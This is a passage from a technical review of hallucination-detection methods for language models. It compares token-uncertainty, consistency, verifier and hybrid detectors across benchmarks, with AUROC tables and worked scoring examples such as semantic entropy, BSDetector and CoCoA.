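Su and colleagues computed the three measures of complementarity for every pair of detectors and averaged them by type of pair.

| Pair | Disagreement rate | Oracle gain | Error-correction rate |
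|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal detectors | 31.5% | 0.118 | 50% |
| Two verifiers | 37.9% | 0.102 | 50% |
| One of each | 42.8% | 0.144 | 63% |

If two detectors err independently, each corrects the other's errors at a rate equal to its own accuracy, so their average error-correction rate equals their average accuracy. Treating the averages for mixed pairs as describing a single pair gives accuracies of about 74% and 60%, or 67% on average. The observed error-correction rate of 63% is only slightly lower, so the errors of mixed pairs seem close to independent. The same rough calculation gives average accuracies of 69% for two internal detectors and 64% for two verifiers. Their error-correction rates are much lower, at 50%, so detectors of the same kind share many errors.

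Combining two detectors doesn't necessarily help just because their errors are independent, as the coin-toss example showed. Many of the detectors in these averages were poor. Of the 156 AUROCs for internal detectors, 26 are below 0.5, and semantic entropy scored only 0.314 on PopQA with Llama. Su and colleagues also don't state the thresholds they used to turn scores into verdicts, although all three measures depend on them.

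### Failed searches and varied phrasing

Su and colleagues use a few examples to show how each kind fails. Asked who plays Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch film, the model correctly named Taylor Momsen. One search found no passage about Momsen, and the verifier flagged the answer. When another search returned a passage that named her, the verifier accepted the answer.

Missing evidence can also cause the verifier to miss an error. The model credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, but Barry De Vorzon wrote it. The verifier passed this answer when the search found nothing about the composer, and flagged it when a passage named De Vorzon. The verifier's instructions are to treat anything the documents don't mention as a hallucination, so it followed them in the false alarm about Momsen but not when it missed the *S.W.A.T.* error.

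Adding the answer to the search query can help find the right passage. In Su and colleagues' table, this raised AUROC in 9 of 12 tests for the LLM verifier but in only 6 of 12 for the BERT verifier, although they say that it consistently improved results.

Internal detectors raised the usual false alarms over wording. They passed "There are 50 states in the United States" but flagged a correct answer that said Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation and then described how the band began. The model's uncertainty could have been about how to continue the sentence, not about which band formed first. Su and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count how often they occur.

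### The average and the pipeline

The simpler of the two hybrid designs averages one internal score and one verifier score with equal weights. Su and colleagues chose equal weights to show that the method works without tuning. They tested four such averages, including one that combines LLM-QA with LNPE, a length-normalised entropy.

The other design is a staged check called the evidence-aware pipeline. LLM-QA first classifies the retrieved passages as supporting the answer, contradicting it or containing too little information. The pipeline accepts either of the first two verdicts. If there is too little information, it uses an internal detector's score instead. In the Momsen example, the pipeline would ignore the failed search and check how uncertain the model was about its answer.

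### Testing the claim that hybrids win consistently

Su and colleagues conclude that hybrids consistently outperform all individual approaches. The best of the five hybrids beats the best of the 17 single detectors in 10 of the 12 tests, by 0.003 to 0.059. But the best hybrid often differs from test to test, and an operator has to choose one before seeing the results. The next table gives AUROC for the two hybrids that use LLM-QA, for the components the paper names, and for the best single detector in each test.

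| Model and questions | LLM-QA | LNPE | Average of the two | Pipeline | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2Wiki bridge | 0.535 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Llama, 2Wiki comparison | 0.571 | 0.765 | 0.690 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| Llama, HotpotQA comparison | 0.660 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.799 | 0.754 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.763 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.487 | 0.585 | 0.539 | 0.809 | 0.826 |
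| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.767 |
| Qwen, 2Wiki bridge | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, 2Wiki comparison | 0.588 | 0.739 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.745 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA comparison | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.823 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.747 | 0.682 | 0.803 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.683 | 0.624 | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.702 | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.812 |

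Averaging LLM-QA with LNPE beat the better of the two in six tests, tied in one and lost in five. The average won or tied in all seven tests where both methods scored above 0.62, and lost in all five where LLM-QA scored below 0.59. This fits the earlier condition for averaging to help.

In the six tests where averaging won, it gained about as much as expected from independent detectors, with AUROCs within 0.02 of the normal-score model's predictions. On Natural Questions with Llama, for example, the model predicts 0.825 for two independent detectors with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.737, and the average scored 0.822. This supports the finding that the detectors' errors are nearly independent, and it doesn't depend on any threshold. In the other six tests, the average scored up to 0.06 below the prediction, which could happen if LLM-QA's scores were more spread out than LNPE's and therefore dominated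 the average.

Averaging each detector's 12 AUROCs shows how well it would have done as a fixed choice.

| Detector or hybrid | Mean AUROC | Tests in which it beat its better part |
|---|---|---|
| LNPE | 0.688 | – |
| BERT-QA, the best single detector by this measure | 0.690 | – |
| BERT-QA with MIND | 0.692 | 5 of 12 |
| BERT-Q with EUBHD, a refined token-uncertainty score | 0.715 | 7 of 12 |
| LLM-QA with LNPE | 0.716 | 6 of 12 |
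| BERT-Q with LNPE | 0.735 | 8 of 12 |
| Pipeline (assuming LLM-QA and LNPE) | 0.758 | 9 of 12 |

Hybrids look better by this measure than they do test by test. All five have a higher mean than any single detector, though the lowest leads by only 0.002. Averaging BERT-Q with LNPE gains 0.045 over BERT-QA. An operator who didn't know which detector would suit the questions would therefore have done better with most of these hybrids. But adding a second detector to the best one for a particular task could have reduced accuracy. On 2Wiki comparison questions with Llama, adding LLM-QA to LNPE lowered AUROC from 0.765 to 0.690.

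The UniFact results have no error bars, but other data give a rough idea of their size. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) also used 500 answers per dataset and found standard deviations in AUROC of mostly 0.02 to 0.05. The framework's code page, *UniFact*, lists 200 hallucinations among Llama's 500 TriviaQA answers. With those counts, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.023 for an AUROC of 0.75. The difference between two detectors tested on the same answers usually has a smaller error, especially when one detector is part of the other. Even so, the hybrids' lead of 0.003 on Qwen's bridge questions means little, while their gains of 0.05 or more are harder to attribute to chance.

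### Which parts the pipeline used

The pipeline has the highest mean, but its results are the hardest to interpret. It beat both LLM-QA and LNPE in all six tests with Llama and in three of six with Qwen. On PopQA with Llama, it scored 0.809, while LLM-QA scored 0.487 and LNPE 0.585. Switching between two weak detectors could produce that score only if each were accurate on the answers it handled and well below chance on most of the other answers.

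The pipeline may have used an internal detector other than LNPE. Su and colleagues specify LLM-QA as the verifier but name LNPE only as an example of a fallback, and the appendix doesn't list the pipeline's parts. On PopQA, MIND scored 0.804 with Llama and EUBHD scored 0.813 with Qwen, close to the pipeline's 0.809 and 0.810. These scores are consistent with a fallback chosen separately for each test, but they don't prove it. If the researchers used the test results to make those choices, the pipeline's mean of 0.758 overstates what an operator could expect.

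Su and colleagues also don't explain how the pipeline recognises missing evidence. The printed prompt for LLM-QA allows only a number from 0 to 1, with no "not enough information" option, so the pipeline must have used another prompt or a rule for converting the number. The *UniFact* page gives commands for running the single detectors but not the hybrids. No other group seems to have published a replication.

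### Verifiers that don't notice missing evidence

The pipeline's fallback helps only if the verifier reports when it lacks evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this. A model reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it. The researchers remove the cited sentences, ask again, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone.

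The models that Deng and colleagues tested often kept their verdicts after the researchers removed the cited evidence. For example, Llama 3 8B accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London and cited a sentence that supported it. Without that sentence, the model accepted the claim again but cited a sentence that did not support it. Deng and colleagues conclude that such verifiers rely partly on what they learned in training. Some of the repeated verdicts may have been justified, because the remaining sentences can contain further evidence. The researchers acknowledge that benchmark annotations often omit valid evidence.

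This behaviour would weaken the pipeline when retrieval fails, which is when it most needs its fallback. Suppose a search for Masahito Noto finds nothing useful, but the verifier also associates the name with baseball. It would return "supported", and the pipeline would never check the model's uncertainty. Conversely, in the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues described earlier, the verifier sometimes abstained even when given the full evidence. The pipeline would then pass a claim that the evidence could settle to a weaker detector.

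Deng and colleagues propose a training method to make verifiers rely more on the evidence. They show the verifier each claim with and without its supporting evidence, and train it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is missing. To avoid teaching it to ignore evidence that annotators overlooked, they have three language models search for further supporting sentences and remove any that at least two of them identify. They report that verifiers trained this way depend more on the evidence than those trained with standard fine-tuning.

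### Choosing the fallback

The internal detector matters as much as the verifier when searches often fail. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three models. Detectors that read activations often did better than those that use token probabilities. They suggest using such checks to complement retrieval.

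INTRA can score a claim from any source. A language model reads the claim, and a probe at each middle layer estimates whether the claim is true. INTRA rescales these estimates and combines them in a weighted sum. The weights come from a separate part of the training data.

UniFact, by contrast, found that LNPE outperformed two detectors that read activations, with a mean AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.647 for MIND and 0.561 for SAPLMA. But the tasks differ. UniFact takes token probabilities from the model as it writes its own answer, while Vazhentsev and colleagues have the model read an isolated claim, often written by someone else. A low probability in that case may mean only that the model would have phrased the claim differently. LNPE may therefore be a reasonable fallback for a model's own answers but a poor one for claims taken from other text.

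### FRANQ: weighting the scores by the evidence

The pipeline makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to trust the evidence. FRANQ, a method that Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) describe in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses a sliding weight instead. It is designed for models that read retrieved passages before answering. It estimates

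P(true) = F · P(true if supported) + (1 − F) · P(true if unsupported),

where F is the probability that the passages support the claim. A trained classifier called AlignScore supplies F, and two uncertainty scores supply the other probabilities.

Suppose F, the probability that the passages support the claim, is 0.3. Suppose also that the claim has a 0.9 chance of being true if the passages support it and a 0.5 chance if they don't. FRANQ returns 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. A hard switch that treated the claim as unsupported would return 0.5, ignoring the 0.3 chance that the passages support it.

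For long answers, FRANQ computes the second uncertainty score from the probability the model assigns to the same words when the passages are removed. This matters because a model becomes more confident in a statement that appears in its passages, whether or not the statement is true. For short answers, FRANQ uses two scores based on repeated sampling. For supported claims it uses semantic entropy, and for unsupported claims it uses a measure of how widely the sampled answers vary.

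The two uncertainty scores are on different scales, so Fadeeva and colleagues use labelled claims to convert each into a probability. For each score, they fit a step function that never decreases as the score rises. The main version of FRANQ fits one function on supported claims and the other on unsupported claims, because the same score can imply different error rates in the two groups. About 120 labelled examples were enough for short answers and 300 for long ones.

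The gains on short answers were small. Fadeeva and colleagues report AUROC for two 3-billion-parameter models on four question sets. FRANQ scored higher than the best single detector in four of these eight tests and lower in the other four, with differences of 0.003 to 0.019. Its mean AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.757 for a consistency score, the best single detector across all eight tests. FRANQ's evidence check may have added little because it used passages that the model had already read, whereas in UniFact the models answered from memory and the search brought in new information.

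Results for long answers varied more. FRANQ had a better prediction-rejection ratio than any individual detector for three of four models. Its lead was largest on Falcon 3B (0.354 against 0.258). Fitting both step functions on all claims, without separating supported from unsupported ones, gave ratios from −0.047 to 0.401 across models. Two of the four test sets contained fewer than 30 false claims each, so a few claims could change the ranking of the methods.

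Fadeeva and colleagues also replaced F with a yes-or-no decision, and performance fell consistently. *Grounding Probes* likewise found that averaging two scores worked better than replacing one with the other on uncertain cases. UniFact's pipeline did better than the average of LLM-QA and LNPE in 7 of 12 tests, but this is weak evidence for a hard switch because of the uncertainty about the pipeline's parts.

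Fadeeva and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as wrong dates and names, into half of the retrieved passages, so an answer could match its evidence and still be false. With Llama 3B, AlignScore alone had a prediction-rejection ratio of −0.028, slightly worse than discarding answers at random. FRANQ reached 0.478, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.447. To get this result, the researchers replaced FRANQ's score for supported claims with the model's confidence without the passages, which worked best on the corrupted data. An operator would have to suspect the documents in advance to make the same change.

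## Which errors token uncertainty and consistency can detect

Token uncertainty and consistency need neither documents nor labelled examples, so a system that can't search could combine them. But both signals come from the model that wrote the answer, so both will miss a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability in every sample. They can differ on other errors, and the gain from combining them depends on how often they do.

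### Why both miss confident, repeated errors

For a one-word answer, token uncertainty and consistency measure almost the same thing. The token score uses the model's probability for the answer directly, while a consistency check estimates that probability by sampling. If the probability is 0.98, ten samples will all agree 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and token probability on errors that recurred in all 15 samples, using four models and two question sets. The AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy and from 0.46 to 0.63 for token probability. Token probability scored higher in seven of the eight tests, so it adds some information, but it did not detect these errors well in any of them.

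A model can also be confidently wrong on questions it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the prompt slightly, for example by having a child ask for help with a school project. They measured the model's certainty in the resulting hallucinations by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. On each measure, 10% to 40% of the hallucinations exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated them from correct answers. Each share covers a single measure, so these figures don't show how many hallucinations exceeded all three thresholds.

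### How the two signals can differ

Token uncertainty and consistency can disagree when the answer is longer than one word. Suppose the model writes a ten-word sentence in which the word naming the sport has a probability of 0.50 and the other nine words each have a probability of 0.95. The length-normalised score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.89 per word, which looks confident. But about half of the samples will name a different sport, so a consistency check will detect the uncertainty.

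The opposite can happen when the model always gives the same wrong answer but words it in many ways. Each wording then has a low probability, although every sample contains the answer "baseball". Token uncertainty would flag this error and consistency would miss it, but token uncertainty would also flag correct answers that can be worded in many ways.

Liu measured how much token uncertainty adds when the samples agree. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all ten samples matched on 40% of 790 questions. A consistency score is the same for all of these answers, so its AUROC is 0.500 by definition. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same answers, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on.

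### The DECK grid

Chauhan sorts hallucinations into four cells by these two signals, and the cells' initials spell DECK. The examples below are wrong answers to the question about Noto's sport.

| Cell | Token probability | Samples | Example | Detectors that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | High | Vary | "Baseball", then "tennis", then "judo", each in a confidently worded sentence | Consistency, LLM judge |
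| Entrenched | High | Repeat | "Baseball" every time, with a probability of 0.98 | LLM judge from another provider |
| Confabulation | Low | Vary | A different sport each time, each with a low probability | All three |
| Knotted | Low | Repeat | "Baseball" every time, with a low probability | Token uncertainty, LLM judge |

If the grid is right, combining token uncertainty with consistency can detect errors in every cell except Entrenched. A judge can catch an Entrenched error only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

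The same mistake can fall into different cells for different models. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model may default to a common answer such as "politician". Chauhan suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeat this answer with high token probability, which makes the error Entrenched, while Llama 3 8B repeats it with low probability, which makes it Knotted.

### How well the tests support the grid

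Chauhan tested these three models on four question sets: TriviaQA, HaluEval, PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame) and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. Each combination of model and question set had about 500 answers. Chauhan compared 15 scorers, of which six measure consistency by comparing five sampled answers, five use token probabilities and four are LLM judges.

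For each of the twelve combinations, the grid uses the scorer of each kind with the highest AUROC. In seven of them, the token-probability scorer was P(True), so the token axis there measures the model's rating of its own answer rather than the probability of the answer's words.

The first comparison, between token uncertainty and consistency, can't test the grid. These two scores define the cells, so they can disagree only on Drift and Knotted answers. They disagreed on 21% to 42% of hallucinations.

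The published counts for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA are enough to calculate what merging the two verdicts would achieve. The model gave 205 hallucinated answers and 295 correct ones.

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 142 (69%) | 58 (20%) |
| P(True) alone | 147 (72%) | 64 (22%) |
| Either | 170 (83%) | 93 (32%) |
| Both | 119 (58%) | 29 (10%) |

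Both scorers missed the same 35 hallucinations, about twice the 18 expected if their misses were independent. Flagging every answer that either scorer flags catches 23 more hallucinations than P(True) alone, but also flags 29 more correct answers. The detection rate minus the false positive rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, so lowering the threshold on one scorer would have given most of the apparent gain. Averaging the scores could do better, as it did in the earlier example of the "either" and "both" rules.

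Comparing each scorer with a judge is a better test because the judge does not define the cells. On PopQA with Llama, 72% of the hallucinations on which consistency and the judge disagreed were Knotted or Entrenched. Consistency passes answers in those cells, so the judge had caught errors that consistency missed, as expected from the grid. But with GPT-4o, 70% of such disagreements were Confabulations. Consistency flags every answer in that cell, so the judge must have missed those hallucinations, which it should catch according to the grid. Chauhan nevertheless counts this result as support for adding a judge.

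Another test uses labels from the questions, not from any scorer. The table shows the share of answers that fell into the predicted cells.

| Questions | Predicted cell | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (500) | Entrenched | 62% | 72% | 71% |
| HaluEval, designed to mislead (500) | Entrenched or Knotted | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| PopQA, famous subjects (45) | Entrenched | 87% | 67% | 53% |
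| PopQA, obscure subjects (115) | Confabulation | 50% | 38% | 38% |

The predicted cells include the most common one in every case. When Chauhan set the thresholds on separate data, this held in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was HaluEval with Llama, where Confabulation became the most common cell.

The results for famous subjects are weak evidence. They cover only 45 questions, and only Llama's answers about famous subjects differed clearly from its answers about moderately famous ones. The test also includes correct answers, as Chauhan acknowledges. Models usually give correct answers about famous subjects confidently and repeatedly, so these answers would fall in the Entrenched cell even if the model never hallucinated.

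The 72% and 71% for unanswerable questions are also less informative than they look, because they reflect only the token axis. The consistency scorer chosen for GPT-4o and Gemini checks for exact matches between answers. It gave every answer a score of zero, and the threshold then labelled them all "consistent". Of the three figures, only Llama's 62% measures repetition.

### When a question has no answer

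The unanswerable questions produced the worst detection results. Chauhan graded a response as correct if it expressed doubt or declined to answer, and as a fabrication otherwise. By this standard, 92.8% of Llama's responses were fabrications, as were 90.6% of GPT-4o's and 88.0% of Gemini's. The grader searched for set phrases such as "I don't know", so it may have counted some sensible answers as fabrications because they expressed doubt in other words.

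Across the three models, 33 of the 45 AUROCs were below 0.5, and the highest was 0.587. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scorers had AUROCs below 0.5. The AUROC for its P(True) scorer fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331, so it scored a randomly chosen fabrication as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen refusal about two times in three. These figures are imprecise because each model gave only 36 to 60 correct responses.

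Chauhan calls this a "universal blind spot" of detectors that use only a model's outputs. He argues that they must fail by construction, because token probabilities are high, samples agree, and a judge model can't determine the answer either. The argument holds for fabrications that have high token probabilities and recur across samples, but the scores don't show that the outputs carry no useful information. Reversing GPT-4o's P(True) would give a score of 0.669 on these questions. It would also make the score on trivia much worse, so an operator would need to know in advance which questions have no answer.

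Combining detectors did not solve the problem. Chauhan reports that AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 whatever the ensemble weights. The published comparison covers the best judge alone, that judge with one token or consistency scorer, and a weighted average of the top three scorers. It doesn't include a combination of only token uncertainty and consistency, but neither provided a useful signal.

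The activations of Llama 3 8B contained slightly more information. A probe trained on trivia and tested on the unanswerable questions scored 0.43 at the last of the 32 layers, 0.61 at layer 24 and 0.63 at layer 8. After correction for testing four layers, only the result at layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Probes can do much better on questions that have answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs on TruthfulQA of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy.

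### Do detectors get worse as models improve?

On TriviaQA, the best scorer of each of the three kinds had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. Chauhan interprets this as a shift towards Entrenched errors in stronger models. Results on the other question sets were more mixed.

| Best scorer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
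|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, consistency | 0.810 | 0.653 | 0.655 |
| TriviaQA, token probability | 0.791 | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| HaluEval, consistency | 0.656 | 0.579 | 0.571 |
| HaluEval, token probability | 0.638 | 0.582 | 0.530 |
| PopQA, consistency | 0.666 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| PopQA, token probability | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.686 |

On PopQA, consistency worked better than token probability for the two stronger models but worse for GPT-4o. The three models differ in much more than ability, so the study can't isolate the effect of ability.

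Grading errors could explain part of the drop on TriviaQA. The grader checked whether the response contained the reference answer, so it could mark a correct answer as wrong if the wording differed. Such mistakes matter more for GPT-4o, which had only 98 apparent errors, than for Llama, which had 205. But grading errors could lower a consistency score from 0.81 to 0.65 only if about half of GPT-4o's apparent errors were correct answers, which seems too many.

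Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a shift by counting errors for nine models in two families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed the same or rose slightly.

This shift can lower a detector's AUROC even if the detector works as well as before on each type of error. Suppose a small model makes 70 varying errors and 30 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 20 varying errors and 30 repeated ones. On science questions, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.882 on varying errors and 0.461 on repeated ones. With these values, the overall AUROC falls from 0.76 for the small model to 0.63 for the larger one, although the larger model makes half as many errors in total and the same number of repeated ones.

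Training, as well as size, may contribute to the shift. Liu compared versions of Qwen3 14B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The share of questions on which all samples agreed rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. In another model family, most of the increase came from training on people's preferences between answers. After that stage, token entropy was still 66% of its original level, which may be why token scores could still help detect errors where consistency could not. The effect depends on how a model is trained, since another preference-trained model gave matching samples on only 0.5% of questions.

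Studies of newer models also found many repeated errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was therefore more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate overall. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions, which would not affect open questions. On law-school admission questions, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that frontier models gave the same answer five times out of five on 89% to 97% of questions, and that they typically repeated their wrong answers too.

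*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) includes two generations of Gemini Flash in one comparison. The AUROC of ten-sample consistency was 0.810 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.734 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the AUROC of the confidence that the models stated in words rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.809. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC was 0.749 for consistency and 0.851 for stated confidence.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, so nothing else about the model changed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. Consistency still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning and 0.87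 to 0.96 without. Three of the five benchmarks tested mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers, so these scores may not carry over to factual questions.

Reasoning can also change what token probability indicates. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for each model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of the answer's tokens had a positive weight without reasoning and a negative weight with reasoning, possibly because the model copies out the answer its written reasoning has reached with high probability, whether or not that answer is right. The negative weight could also come from overlap with the other five signals, as in the 2 : −1 rule described earlier. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes. Weights tuned in one mode may therefore be wrong in the other.

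Not every study finds a decline. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models that answer questions about images. Average AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.75, and model size and generation had little effect. The evidence that repeated errors make up a growing share of all errors is stronger than the evidence that every detector gets worse. There is less evidence on token uncertainty for the newest models, partly because some providers withhold token probabilities. For this reason, Chauhan could use Claude Sonnet 4.6 only as a judge.

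### Refusing or searching before scoring

For unanswerable questions, Chauhan recommends an "abstention envelope" instead of a larger ensemble. This check would send questions outside the model's scope to refusal or retrieval before any detector scores an answer. Chauhan doesn't build or test one, and it would have to recognise these questions without relying on the scores that failed.

Asking a model whether a concept exists before asking what it means could prevent some fabrications. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that don't exist. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. However, models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones.

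Another option is to instruct the model to refuse or to add a gate that blocks unsupported answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested both on three OpenAI models that hallucinated on 30% to 50% of items without either. The instruction eliminated hallucinations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both then refused 10% of the answerable items. With the gate alone, the models hallucinated on 18% to 24% of items and wrongly refused none. Using both reduced hallucinations to between 0% and 4%. But when the models had no documents, the gate blocked answers to 98% to 100% of TruthfulQA questions, even though those questions have answers. A gate like this suits systems that should answer only from documents, not ones that answer from memory.

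Refusing more often can reduce hallucinations, but it can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more of the rest. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

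A high refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model is refusing the questions it can't answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, so abstention depended much more on a model's general tendency to answer than on whether a right answer was available.

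Some models are better at admitting what they don't know. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that stronger models were generally more likely to express uncertainty about invented people and things. But *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that all six of its models usually admitted when they could not answer a factual question, while two of the three frontier models in the same comparison guessed almost every time. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily refuse when it should.

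Routing to retrieval works only if the answer exists somewhere and the search finds it. Similarly, routing to a larger model works only if that model has the facts the smaller one lacks. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, abandoned their test on PopQA because the larger model often lacked the same facts.

Even a perfect check for unanswerable questions would miss the other Entrenched errors. For example, it would not flag the question about Masahito Noto, which has an answer and whose wording doesn't suggest that a model will get it wrong. The system therefore has to consult outside evidence or another model even when both scores indicate low uncertainty.

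## Scores that join token uncertainty with consistency

Several methods combine token uncertainty and consistency into one score without labelled examples. The two signals can correct each other on some errors, but no formula built only from them can catch the confident, repeated errors that both miss.

The same five samples can show how these methods differ. Suppose a model answers "Baseball" to the question about Masahito Noto's sport, and the system then samples five more answers with these illustrative probabilities: "Baseball" (0.40), "He plays baseball" (0.10), "Football" (0.20), "Soccer" (0.05) and "Basketball" (0.05).

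### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. An entailment classifier groups the samples that mean the same thing, and the method adds up the probabilities in each group. In the form that Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) give in *CoCoA*, the score is

semantic entropy = −Σ (nₖ/M) · log Pₖ,

where M is the number of samples, nₖ is the number in group k, and Pₖ is the group's total probability. The samples form three groups: baseball (two samples, total 0.50), football (two samples, total 0.25) and basketball (one sample, 0.05). The score is −(0.4 log 0.50 + 0.4 log 0.25 + 0.2 log 0.05) = 1.43.

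Without grouping, the average of −log p over the five samples is 2.16. Grouping lowers the score because it counts "football" and "soccer" as one answer.

### BSDetector

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller describe in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023), doesn't use token probabilities. It combines consistency with the model's rating of its own answer, so it also works with services that withhold probabilities. Its formula is a weighted average:

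confidence = β · O + (1 − β) · S.

Kang and colleagues explain that the observed consistency, O, depends on how strongly each sample contradicts the answer and whether it matches the answer exactly. Two of the five samples don't contradict "Baseball", which gives 0.4, and one matches it exactly, which gives 0.2. If both parts have equal weight, O is their average, 0.3.

S is the self-rating. The system asks the model whether the answer is correct and scores "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. If the model replies "correct" once and "not sure" once, S is the average, 0.75. With β = 0.5, the confidence is 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525.

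BSDetector can also choose between candidate answers by scoring each one against the same samples. "Football" has an O of 0.3 as well, because "Soccer" doesn't contradict it, so the choice depends on the self-rating. If the model rates "Football" as correct both times, that answer has a confidence of 0.65 and replaces "Baseball".

### Why some mergers lose to plain sequence probability

Semantic entropy requires several extra answers, yet it can do worse than the probability of the answer the user sees. Vashurin and colleagues compared the two on three models and three tasks, using greedy decoding to generate the answers. Sequence probability had the better prediction-rejection ratio in all nine cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.409 on question answering, 0.399 on translation and 0.328 on summarization, while semantic entropy scored 0.356, 0.343 and 0.033.

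Vashurin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models assign very different probabilities to equivalent answers, so sums of those probabilities are unstable. Suppose the system in the example had drawn "He plays football", with a probability of 0.02, instead of "Football". The meanings of the five samples would not change, but the football group's total would fall from 0.25 to 0.07 and semantic entropy would rise from 1.43 to 1.94.

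The other explanation is that an average over all samples gives each question one score, regardless of which answer the system shows the user. In this example, semantic entropy is 1.43 whether that answer is "Baseball", which two samples support, or "Basketball", which only one supports.

### CoCoA

CoCoA scores only the answer shown. It multiplies that answer's token uncertainty by its mean dissimilarity to the samples:

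CoCoA = u · (1/M) · Σ (1 − sᵢ),

where u is the token uncertainty and sᵢ is the similarity between the answer and sample i, from 0 to 1. Vashurin and colleagues use three versions of u: −log p for the whole answer, its length-normalised form (which they call perplexity), and the mean entropy per token. A trained sentence-comparison model supplies the similarities.

For "Baseball", u is −log 0.40 = 0.92. Two samples agree with it and three don't, so the mean dissimilarity is 0.6 and the score is 0.55. The table shows the score each sample would have received if it had been the answer.

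| Answer shown | −log p | Mean dissimilarity | CoCoA | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
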